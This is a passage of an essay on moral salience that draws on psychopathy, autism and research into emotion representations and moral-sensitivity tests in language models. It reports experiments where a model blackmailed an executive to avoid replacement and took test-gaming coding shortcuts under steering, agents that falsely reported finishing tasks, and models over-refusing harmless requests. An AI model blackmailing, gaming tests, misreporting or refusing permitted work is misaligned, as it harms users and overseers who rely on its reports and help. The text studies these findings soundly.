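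Larsen may well be right about the courts, which need a test that works for individuals. His claim about psychology is harder to assess, because many studies compare psychopaths only with other prisoners. If both groups attend too little to other people, the comparison will hide it. But the doubts are too serious for a theory of moral salience to rest on psychopathy. Newman's startle experiments make it likely that attention affects how some people respond to threats, but they don't show whether a person who felt nothing would notice what matters. No experiment on psychopaths could show this, since all psychopaths feel something.

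### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling, yet they care about treating others well and often take great trouble over it. Kennett concluded that moral agents need concern for reasons. They have to see that another person's interests can give them a reason to act, whatever they themselves want. An autistic person can have this concern even if he has to work out by explicit reasoning that someone is upset, but Kennett thought that psychopaths lack it. Her view owes much to Kant, who held that respect for the moral law can move people without help from sympathy.

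One objection is that "empathy" covers two abilities, recognising what someone feels and caring about it. Autistic people more often have trouble with the first than the second. Psychopaths are said to have the opposite problem, since manipulating people successfully requires reading them well. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children could distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and he took this to show that their response to distress was intact. If so, autistic people's morality may depend on sympathy after all. The claim that they lack empathy is also disputed, partly because non-autistic people misread autistic people as well.

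Victoria McGeer also objected that concern for reasons may itself be emotional. Some autistic people are passionate about order and consistency, and feel strongly that everyone should follow the same rules. Their moral concern may come from that passion instead of from sympathy. Kennett can answer that having feelings about reasons is different from being moved only by feelings. But people who care deeply about fairness are poor evidence that someone could be moral without caring about anything.

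Her argument better explains how people can notice needs without quick intuitive empathy. Suppose a colleague of Leo's rarely picks up hints, knows this about himself, and so asks everybody whether they need help with the move. He will find out about Ana even if the remark in the email means nothing to him, and he may find people a more intuitive reader would miss. His method works only if he knows what to ask and wants to ask.

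### Whether AI systems are like psychopaths

Newspapers often describe AI systems as psychopaths because they can talk about emotions without, it seems, having any. Nerantzi takes the comparison seriously. She says it assumes that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and that both are good at choosing means to their ends. She has in mind AI agents designed to achieve assigned goals as well as possible, and "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but controlled enough to do well in an office. With no moral emotion to restrain it, such an AI agent might blackmail an opponent to win at chess.

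Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility. Psychopaths know what they are doing, so courts hold them responsible for their crimes. She argues that people who think an AI system cannot be responsible because it has no moral emotions should ask whether the same reasoning excuses psychopaths. She doesn't claim that the two cases must have the same answer, because they also differ in that psychopaths are conscious and can suffer, and she sees insufficient evidence that either is true of AI systems.

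That difference also makes the comparison a weaker guide to behaviour. Psychopaths get bored, enjoy excitement, and want money or admiration. Someone like that might notice Ana's difficulty and exploit it, perhaps by offering help in return for a favour. Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents calculators of their own interest, but she also describes the agents as pursuing goals that other people have given them. Such an agent could still do great harm in pursuing a badly chosen goal, but it would not act out of greed or boredom unless it had acquired something like those motives.

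The comparison also relies on evidence from the wrong people. Most of the experiments tested prisoners with high checklist scores, not successful executives, and the results suggest that psychopaths' emotions are weaker or harder to trigger, not missing. A lack of feeling also doesn't imply Newman's bottleneck. A system could feel nothing and still take in the colour of every letter while reporting whether it was a capital. Research on prisoners can't show whether a particular language model overlooks Ana when it is busy with the schedule.

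One headline Nerantzi cites was about Norman, an image-captioning program that its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2018 as the world's first psychopath AI. They trained it on captions from an internet forum about death, then showed it inkblots. A program trained on ordinary pictures described one inkblot as birds on a branch, while Norman described it as a man being electrocuted. There is no reason to think either program felt anything. Their descriptions differed because they had learned from different captions.

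## What language models take over from human writing about what matters

Norman learned from captions about death. A language model learns from a much larger and more varied body of writing, but it also depends on what people chose to write down. People tend to write about what struck them, dwell on it, and describe it in loaded words, so that Ana is "lugging" her boxes while an engineer is "carrying" his tools. If emotions made these things stand out to the writers, a model that learns to predict their writing may learn what stood out to them.

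Suppose a story in the training data contains the sentence "Ana tucked her stick under one arm, picked up the box and looked at the stairs." Using the words before "stairs", the model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave "stairs" a low probability, training slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make "stairs" more likely in such a context. Writers often mention a stick and a heavy box together because the character is about to have trouble. Over many such passages, the adjustments can make the model sensitive to the combination without anyone writing a rule about it.

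A model that can describe what a narrator would notice may still give it no weight in other kinds of text. Most office schedules list lifts, desks and keys but don't mention people's legs. A model that produced only the most typical schedule would leave Ana out too, even if it could write a moving story about her. Post-training can change this. If the people or programs that rate a model's answers give higher ratings to schedules that find Ana a helper, training will make such schedules more likely, perhaps even in situations that nobody rated.

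However, people don't write down things that matter if everybody already knows them. A removal firm's instructions, for example, don't tell workers not to lock a colleague in the van. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. These omissions may do little harm here, because novelists and court reporters describe what happens when someone breaks an unwritten rule.

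It is harder to make up for what the writers never noticed. If nobody had seen Ana struggling, the office's messages would look just like those of an office where everyone could manage their own boxes. Into the 1980s, many surgeons gave newborns little or no anaesthetic because they believed newborns hardly felt pain. A model trained only on those surgeons' notes would have been unlikely to bring up pain. Today's models can learn about the mistake because other people noticed it and wrote about it.

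### Emotion vectors

The most detailed evidence that a model acquires emotional patterns from text comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token of text, which is a word or part of a word. One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. The further the point lies in the direction for fear, the more strongly the model represents fear.

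To find these directions, the researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For every word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, so a nervous character might have sweaty palms. The researchers then fed the stories back into Claude and averaged its activity for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average across all the emotions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. They also removed from the results the main patterns of variation in Claude's activity on a set of emotionally neutral dialogues. They called the resulting directions emotion vectors.

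The vectors were active in passages that Claude had not written but that fitted the emotion, even when a message only implied it. In one test, a cheerful user says they took Tylenol, their pain is gone and they want help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. The number and the painkiller matter mainly in combination, like Ana's stick and her boxes. The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger and not to the user's mood.

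In another case, a user asked for ways to "maximize engagement" among young, low-income players of a mobile game who were spending heavily on its games of chance. The "angry" vector was active while Claude reasoned that these players were vulnerable and that the request would exploit them.

The researchers tested whether the vectors influence behaviour by strengthening or weakening them, which is known as steering. They first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings, and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones. Strengthening "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity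 that won half its comparisons before steering would win about 77 per cent with "blissful" strengthened and 15 per cent with "hostile" strengthened.

Steering also changed how often Claude misbehaved. In one test, it played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it had to write a program to add up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could pass by exploiting a pattern in the test lists, but the program would then give wrong answers for some other lists. The table shows how often it chose blackmail or the shortcut when the researchers changed a vector by 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's internal activity.

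| Steering | Blackmail | Coding shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the released one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Across seven coding tasks, Claude cheated about 5 per cent of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent with it strongly increased. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Strong anger made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. In one coding example with "desperate" increased, Claude cheated but its writing showed no desperation.

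Sofroniew and colleagues do not address whether Claude can feel anything. They stress that it has no heartbeat or hormones, and that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's grief usually persists. The vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters. But the researchers think that whether Claude has emotions as humans do may not matter for understanding its behaviour.

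### Whether the vectors change what a model notices

These experiments show that the vectors change what Claude does, but it is much less clear whether they change what it notices. In the blackmail test, Claude learned from the emails about the affair and its own replacement, whichever vector the researchers strengthened. When they suppressed the "nervous" vector, Claude showed fewer moral reservations but still argued that blackmail was "ethically justified". It had evidently considered the moral question, so steering seems to have changed how it answered.

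Steering can also change how Claude evaluates something it has already identified. Claude normally refused when asked to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people of their savings. Moderate steering toward "blissful" led it to call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". It still identified the activity as fraud but no longer treated it as bad. With stronger steering, it stopped mentioning fraud, though a change that large may simply have disrupted its processing.

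A conversation with a painter who believed their paintings predicted disasters comes closer to a change in salience. Without steering, Claude asked how many of the paintings had not come true. When "loving" was strengthened, it left out this question and encouraged the painter to see the paintings as a gift. Perhaps the failed predictions no longer stood out to Claude, but it might equally have represented the objection and not raised it.

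The Tylenol example also shows why the vectors cannot explain everything that Claude picks out. The "terrified" vector became more active only after the model had combined the dose with its context, so it can't have caused the model to combine them. De Sousa's account faced the same circularity problem. As with human emotion, the vector could still affect what happens next. Steering changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers, where the researchers suggest that parts of the model may attend to an option because of the emotion vectors active on it. If so, the vectors would direct attention roughly as de Sousa proposed, but the researchers have not tested this directly.

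A better test would be to give a model the forty messages and weaken its "compassionate" vector as it reads them. Researchers could check whether the schedule still includes a helper for Ana, and then ask the model separately who has difficulty walking. If the schedule included no helper for her but the model answered the question correctly, it had the information but the information was not salient. Researchers would also need to weaken unrelated vectors, to check that not just any interference has the same effect.

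### Evidence from other models

Anthropic has not released the stories or code from its experiments, so other researchers have had to reconstruct them. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated another 205,200 stories with Claude and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained.

In Claude, the emotion vectors differ most in valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and next in arousal (how intense it is), the same two dimensions psychologists have found in human ratings. The correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. In Gemma the figures were 0.72 and 0.67, but arousal appeared as a distinct dimension only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

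This resemblance to human psychology is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the structure reflects which words people use in similar ways. Gemma's stored representations of single words, before it had processed any context, already had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence, though only 0.18 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the resemblance mainly as a check on their method.

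Hollowell also identified the token on which each vector was most active across 47,274 other documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages were generally emotional, so the vectors seem to be most active in the right part of a text, but often not on the detail that makes it emotional.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the models' best layers, the correlations for valence were 0.76 and 0.83, respectively. For arousal, the correlation in both models exceeded 0.4 when the vectors came from stories written by Gemma, but was at most about 0.2 when they came from stories written by Apertus. The choice of stories can evidently affect what researchers conclude about a model.

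Neither replication tested whether the vectors influence behaviour. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes steering experiments on models that process images as well as text. But the evidence that emotion representations exist in different models is still broader than the evidence that these representations drive misconduct such as blackmail.

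Hollowell's result also supports the view that models acquire these patterns in pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors' activity in Claude was similar before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active. It changed Claude's preferences mainly by making harmful activities less attractive, as one would expect if developers reward some inherited patterns and discourage others.

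### Moral categories inside models

Human writing might teach a model what matters through moral categories as well as through emotion. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven models, both after pretraining alone and after further training to follow instructions.

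The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each moral category and about 200 more about breaches of social convention. They compared the models' internal activity on these scenarios to find a direction for each category, then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled. Every direction separated the posts in all seven pretrained models, though sometimes only slightly. The lowest reported score was just over 0.55, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

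Further training changed these directions but didn't create them. It made care much more distinct in one Llama model and all five categories less distinct in one Qwen model. The researchers also found separate components for physical suffering and emotional distress within the direction for care. This resembles the salience structure that Toribio attributes to a virtuous person, whose information is organised around moral categories. However, a model that has a moral category may not use it when processing a message about parking.

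Yu and colleagues also steered the models along these directions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This is good evidence that the directions affect moral judgement, but the questionnaire already lists the considerations the model has to judge. The researchers go too far in also seeing support for the theory that morality has several distinct foundations, because they used the theory's own categories to choose the scenarios and find the directions.

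### Pattern, concern and consciousness

One interpretation is that a model learns what people treat as important without having the concern that led them to treat it that way. It would be like a student with a second-hand textbook whose important passages are already underlined. The student can find those passages without understanding why they matter, but would not know what to look for in an unmarked book. Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies", makes the related argument that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.

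The comparison with underlining probably understates what models learn, since Claude's "terrified" vector responded to a dangerous combination of facts that no one had marked. But the comparison does show what concern would add. If Leo cares whether his colleagues get hurt, he has a reason to check the staff list after dealing with Ana. A model that had only learned that people remark on walking sticks would have no such reason.

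Others may reply that functional emotions are enough, and that calling such a system "affectless" is misleading. The word is accurate if it means only that the system feels nothing, but it also suggests that nothing in the system plays the role that feeling plays in people. The steering experiments show that something plays at least part of that role. The main difficulty for this reply is that the vectors are active only briefly and can represent any character's emotions. If the "compassionate" vector became active at the line about Ana, it might only represent how a narrator would feel about her.

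A model could still have a concern even though the vectors are short-lived. Frijda thought of a concern as a lasting disposition, and a person can care about her child for years without feeling anything about him at most moments. A model's lasting dispositions would lie in its trained weights, which stay the same between conversations. Testing whether it has a concern for people like Ana would require checking whether it reliably protects them in varied circumstances, including when this makes its assigned task harder.

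The philosopher Jen Semler defends a third position in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), that responding to moral reasons does not require consciousness. By consciousness she means subjective experience, such as the way pain feels. On her account, an agent responding to moral reasons must identify morally relevant features, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decisions accordingly. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to recognise that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and be able to choose the slower one.

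Semler argues that experience is only one way of identifying what is relevant. People can recognise a violation of rights from a description without feeling anything, and an agent that knew the neural signs of pain could use them to detect it. She writes that how an agent gets the information doesn't matter, as long as it gets it. She accepts that human beings without feeling might struggle to identify moral situations quickly enough, and that an agent without consciousness might have to rely more on other methods.

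Some philosophers object that such an agent could not fully understand what it had identified. Raffaele Rodogno compares the agent to a blind person with a colour detector, who could use colour words correctly but would miss some of the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red and could learn those connections from others. She adds that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz can answer that people have at least felt pain themselves. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative.

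Her argument is convincing about what is possible but leaves much of the relevance problem unsolved. She suggests that an agent could apply definitions of morally relevant features to its situation, but it would need to know which definitions to apply, and checking them all would bring back the frame problem. She also appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but has no experience. Such a being could pick out the line about Ana, but it would also have states that work just as human emotions do, but without the feeling. The example therefore supports the view that functional emotions are enough, but it doesn't show that an agent could manage without them.

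Semler does not think that machines should make every moral decision, even if they could respond to moral reasons as well as people do. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she imagines artificial agents that reliably identify what is morally relevant and act on it, but have no conscious experience. She denies that we should be as indifferent between a human and such an agent as we would be between two equally good doctors, although she doesn't claim that the human would decide better.

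Her reason is that some decisions require more than moral competence. Human agents can be wronged and can feel emotions, while these artificial agents could not. She argues that this difference matters in some cases involving relationships or responsibility. For example, if nobody carried Ana's boxes and she fell on the stairs, she might want an apology from someone who felt sorry, even if a machine would have been less likely to forget her.

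## Tests of whether language models pick out what matters morally

Researchers can test whether a machine would be less likely to forget Ana. Most tests of moral ability in language models can't show this, because the people who wrote them had already picked out what matters. The laboratory problems that Damasio's patients solved have the same limitation.

### Cases that come already sorted

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writers of test cases pick out the morally relevant details in advance. They keep details that obviously matter and cut eye-catching ones that don't, such as the weather or a brand name. They use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "save", and they usually end with a question that makes clear there is a moral choice. Readers also assume that people mention things for a reason, so every detail in a four-sentence story looks important.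 This assumption helps less with the office messages, because the colleague who mentioned Ana was mainly asking about parking.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the models on their verdicts. Only 23 assessed moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, and some of those did so indirectly, by checking whether verdicts changed when the scenario did. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the relevant details. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

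The survey also found that 66 of the papers used fixed sets of cases. Such cases, and people's comments on them, may have been in a model's training data, which makes it hard to tell understanding from imitation. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant details of a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account but not the day of the week.

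A language model that agrees with people about published moral scenarios may not agree with them about close variants. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then matched people's less well, though the size of the drop depended on the model.

### Models and people on the same cases

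*Discerning What Matters* reports an early direct test of moral sensitivity. The researchers gave short scenarios to people and to six models. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

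The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, and the models did at least as well as people on every task. For the second, the researchers wanted cases that no model could have seen, so they took 30 stories from an unpublished collection. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant detail, then asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best 12. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features of these stories.

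To summarise the judges' choices, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each source of answers a score, β, and in this case the human answers have a score of zero. The chance that a judge prefers a model's answer to the human one is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A model with a score of zero would win half its comparisons with the human answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest on the new scenarios (β = −0.35), which means it would win about 41 per cent, or 1 / (1 + 1.42). The table shows win rates calculated the same way for the other scores for identifying relevant features that differed significantly from zero.

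| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published scenarios | Preferred to the human answer, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features of the new scenarios. But no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models seem to have had difficulty deciding what mattered and how much.

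The comparison put the models at some disadvantage, because the researchers used a model's first answer to each scenario but chose the best of about five human answers. The models therefore lost to better-than-typical human answers. This can't by itself explain the drop in the models' scores between the experiments, because the researchers selected human answers the same way both times. However, a different group of people wrote the second set. If that group wrote better answers, the models' scores would have fallen even if the models' own answers were as good as before.

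The judges are another weak point. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced them. In the second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's, which could mean either that philosophers are no better at noticing what matters or that the judges couldn't recognize better answers. The experiment used only 12 scenarios and six models that their developers have long since replaced, so it is stronger evidence that tidy scenarios can overstate a model's moral sensitivity than that today's models lack it.

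Experts can instead list in advance what a good answer should contain. Chiu and colleagues did this for MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases with 23,018 criteria. The models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, which ran the experiments above. The best models scored between 60 and 70 per cent overall.

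The philosopher Seth Lazar, who leads that laboratory, points out that nobody knows what 60 or 70 per cent means without a human score to compare it with. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes asking models to write the criteria themselves. The models' criteria scored as high as 89 per cent against the experts' criteria and contained fewer ambiguous items. A model that can list what a good answer should mention has evidently identified much of what matters in the case. But asking a model to write criteria also prompts it to be thorough, which an ordinary request for advice does not.

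### Whether noise changes what models list

In July 2026, the same laboratory published a much larger test that needs no human judges, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a sensitive model should still list the same relevant features of a case after they added something irrelevant to it.

Their test, MORPH-1K, consists of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover the categories of moral foundations theory, alone and in pairs, in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The researchers made noisy versions by adding irrelevant details to a case, or by placing an unrelated conversation or story before it. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed the morally relevant features of every version.

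To compare two lists, the researchers used another model to turn each feature into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarity scores.

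Even unrelated cases produce somewhat similar lists, since many involve things like harm or trust. The researchers therefore also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the average similarity as a floor, which was between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 for clean and noisy versions of the same case, and every model scored well above its own floor with every kind of noise. A much smaller model scored at about the floor or below it with several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

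Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved", although he allows that the test may not be discriminating enough. The results show that noise of this kind rarely misleads a capable model, but they are weaker evidence that the models had found the right features to begin with.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could be perfectly stable by giving the same generic answer to everything. Their floors would detect the most extreme version of this, because such a model would also produce near-identical lists for unrelated cases. But the floors would not detect a model that overlooks the same thing every time, because the clean and noisy lists would still match if both left out Ana.

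An average can also hide the loss of a single feature. A model might list ten features of a clean case, nine of which have counterparts in the noisy list, each with a similarity of 0.87. If the tenth, Ana's difficulty, is missing from the noisy list and its closest match there has a similarity of only 0.60, the average is still 0.84, far above any of the floors. In most comparisons, noise did significantly change how many features the models listed. The researchers think the models were mainly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that some of these changes may be moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

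The 2026 cases were probably also easier than the new ones in the 2025 experiment. To make sure each case had clear moral content, the researchers used a dictionary of morally loaded words to reject cases with too few of them, then favoured the clearest examples. Adding irrelevant details diluted this vocabulary but did not remove it, whereas the 2025 experiment had deliberately taken such words out. The better results in 2026 may therefore be partly due to more helpful wording, as well as to better models.

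### When an unrelated story changes the choice

The stories in MORPH-1K come from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which reported a much less reassuring result. The researchers placed the stories before moral questions to see whether models' answers would change. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In some questions, the model had to choose between following a moral rule and breaking it, for example, between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them. For these, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would follow the rule.

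In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by an average of more than 30 percentage points, even in cases where the right choice was clear. The stories did not significantly change how GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, judged everyday actions or quarrels posted on Reddit. However, unpleasant stories did make it less likely to follow the rule in the clear cases.

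Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only a little over 10 points in the most affected model. Most of Llama's 30-point drop must therefore have come from the presence of an unrelated story rather than from its emotional content.

Model size could explain part of the conflict with MORPH-1K. Three of the four models Shaw and colleagues tested had only three or four billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), and the smallest model in the MORPH-1K study also did badly. But Shaw and colleagues also found that larger models were sometimes more sensitive to the stories than smaller ones from the same family, so size can't be the whole explanation.

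The instructions in the MORPH-1K study also let models reason extensively before answering, while Shaw and colleagues' models had to answer "A" or "B" almost at once when choosing between two actions. Letting models reason first reduced the effect of the stories in the clear cases but did not eliminate it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for two models it made the effect larger.

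One model's reasoning after a story about an untidy roommate suggests why. The reasoning covered the possibility that "the user" was now in a bad mood, and what such a person would be likely to do. The stories were written in the second person, so the "you" in them is the same person who then faces the choice. A model trained to predict text could reasonably use a bad morning to predict how the character will behave, even though it has no bearing on how the character ought to behave.

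The most important difference is probably what the researchers measured. MORPH-1K records which features a model lists, while Shaw and colleagues recorded what models chose. A model could list the victim's injuries whether or not it had read the story, yet be less likely to choose to help after reading it. Similarly, Leo might notice Ana's difficulty even after reading a furious complaint about the coffee machine, but be less inclined to do anything about it. The two results are therefore compatible. Researchers would need to record both lists and choices from the same models on the same cases to find out how often this happens.

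### What moves models and what moves people

Ignoring irrelevant details is only part of sensitivity, since a model that ignored every detail would also do that. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models respond to details known to influence people. They used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them.

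The researchers changed each dilemma in up to three ways. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. They then calculated how far each change shifted a model's preference:

preference shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, original version)

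For example, if a model would kill the leader with probability 0.30 when the hostages are strangers and 0.40 when they are family, the shift is 0.10.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 0.05 to 0.15. On average, spelling out the consequences shifted them most, describing suffering vividly shifted them less, and changing the relationship shifted them least. The 132 people surveyed showed the opposite order, with shifts of 0.122 for relationships, 0.105 for vivid suffering and 0.083 for consequences.

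The evidence that models calculate in cases where people rely on feeling is thin. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, while the models' averages come from many more, and the three human figures are close together. Some models also departed from the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, responded more strongly to suffering and relationships than to consequences. Models that had learned from human writing about consequences could also respond to the word "save" without calculating anything.

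Agreeing with people about the original dilemmas did not make a model respond to changes as people do, so a test that only checks verdicts on fixed cases would miss this difference. GPT-4o Mini gave the same kind of answer as the survey in 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, compared with 35 per cent for OpenHermes 2.5, an older and smaller model. Yet across the dilemmas, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's shifts for two of the three changes. For vivid suffering, its correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini.

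The vivid descriptions also come close to testing models for the identifiable victim effect, the doubtful finding that people give more to a particular person than to a statistic. Most models gave suffering more weight when it was described vividly, though the number of victims and the outcome stayed the same. A fuller test would ask a model to choose between one named child and a larger group with greater needs, describing both plainly in one version and adding a moving story about the child in another. If the story changed the model's choice, the model would be making the same kind of mistake as the people who moved Sheri up the waiting list.

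All these results concern how much weight a model gives to an obvious detail. A model that gives hostages twice as much weight after reading about their screams might still miss a passing mention of a colleague's walking stick.

### Noticing without being asked

In every test so far, researchers told the models there was something to find, either by asking for morally relevant features or by presenting a moral choice. Nobody in the office would give Leo such a large hint. De Sousa's proposal was about what stands out before anyone asks a question, so testing whether models notice things unprompted would bear on it most directly.

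Lazar similarly distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them), and accepts that his group has mostly studied the first. He also thinks that anyone who reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all of what moral sensitivity requires. His group has begun testing models on 190 first-person video clips, which contain far more irrelevant detail. It has no human scores for comparison yet, and the test still makes it clear that the task is to analyse the scene.

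Another of his group's experiments, *Blind Refusal*, comes closer to testing unprompted noticing. Models responded to users who wanted help getting around a rule. In some cases, helping would harm nobody, and either the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or the user had a good claim to an exception. In others, the model had good reason to refuse. Nobody asked the models to assess the rule, so they could respond appropriately only by taking account of these differences unprompted. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule. Grok helped almost as indiscriminately, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better, though they too refused some requests they should have granted.

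A model that refuses may still have noticed the injustice. Lazar blames post-training that makes models defer to authority, and a model trained this way might recognise that a rule is absurd and uphold it anyway. The same ambiguity affects most evidence about agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes a gap between knowing and doing, and raises the question of whether a model could score well on moral questions and still behave badly as an agent. Its examples include experiments in which agents faced conflicting goals in an invented company, like the blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues used. The moral problem in these experiments is hard to miss, so bad behaviour is better evidence of a model's priorities than of what it notices.

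In another study that the survey describes, 20 researchers interacted with agents for two weeks. Several times, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They also misrepresented whom they were serving and what other people knew. An agent that loses track of whom it serves is likely to miss whose interests are at stake, but the study was not designed to measure this.

*Вшивайте мораль в код или готовьтесь к бойне* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test called HarvestBench, in which a few units of fuel could outweigh animals' lives in the decisions of autonomous models. As in the office move, the moral problem comes up while the system is pursuing something else. But an agent might run over an animal because it failed to notice that the animal mattered, or because it noticed and decided that the fuel mattered more.

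One way around the problem is to ask a model about every action before an agent takes it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2021 with agents playing text adventure games, using a language model's moral knowledge to steer the agents away from actions it rated as wrong. Theirs was the one paper that Snoswell and colleagues counted as using a raw stream of information. MINT Lab reports that the steering reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent without making the agents worse at the games. The model does not have to notice a wrong unprompted, because it is asked about each action. This works best when the wrong lies in the action itself. Sending out a schedule for an office move is harmless in itself. Leo's schedule is wrong because it leaves Ana out, and a model shown only the proposed action would have no basis for rating it as wrong.

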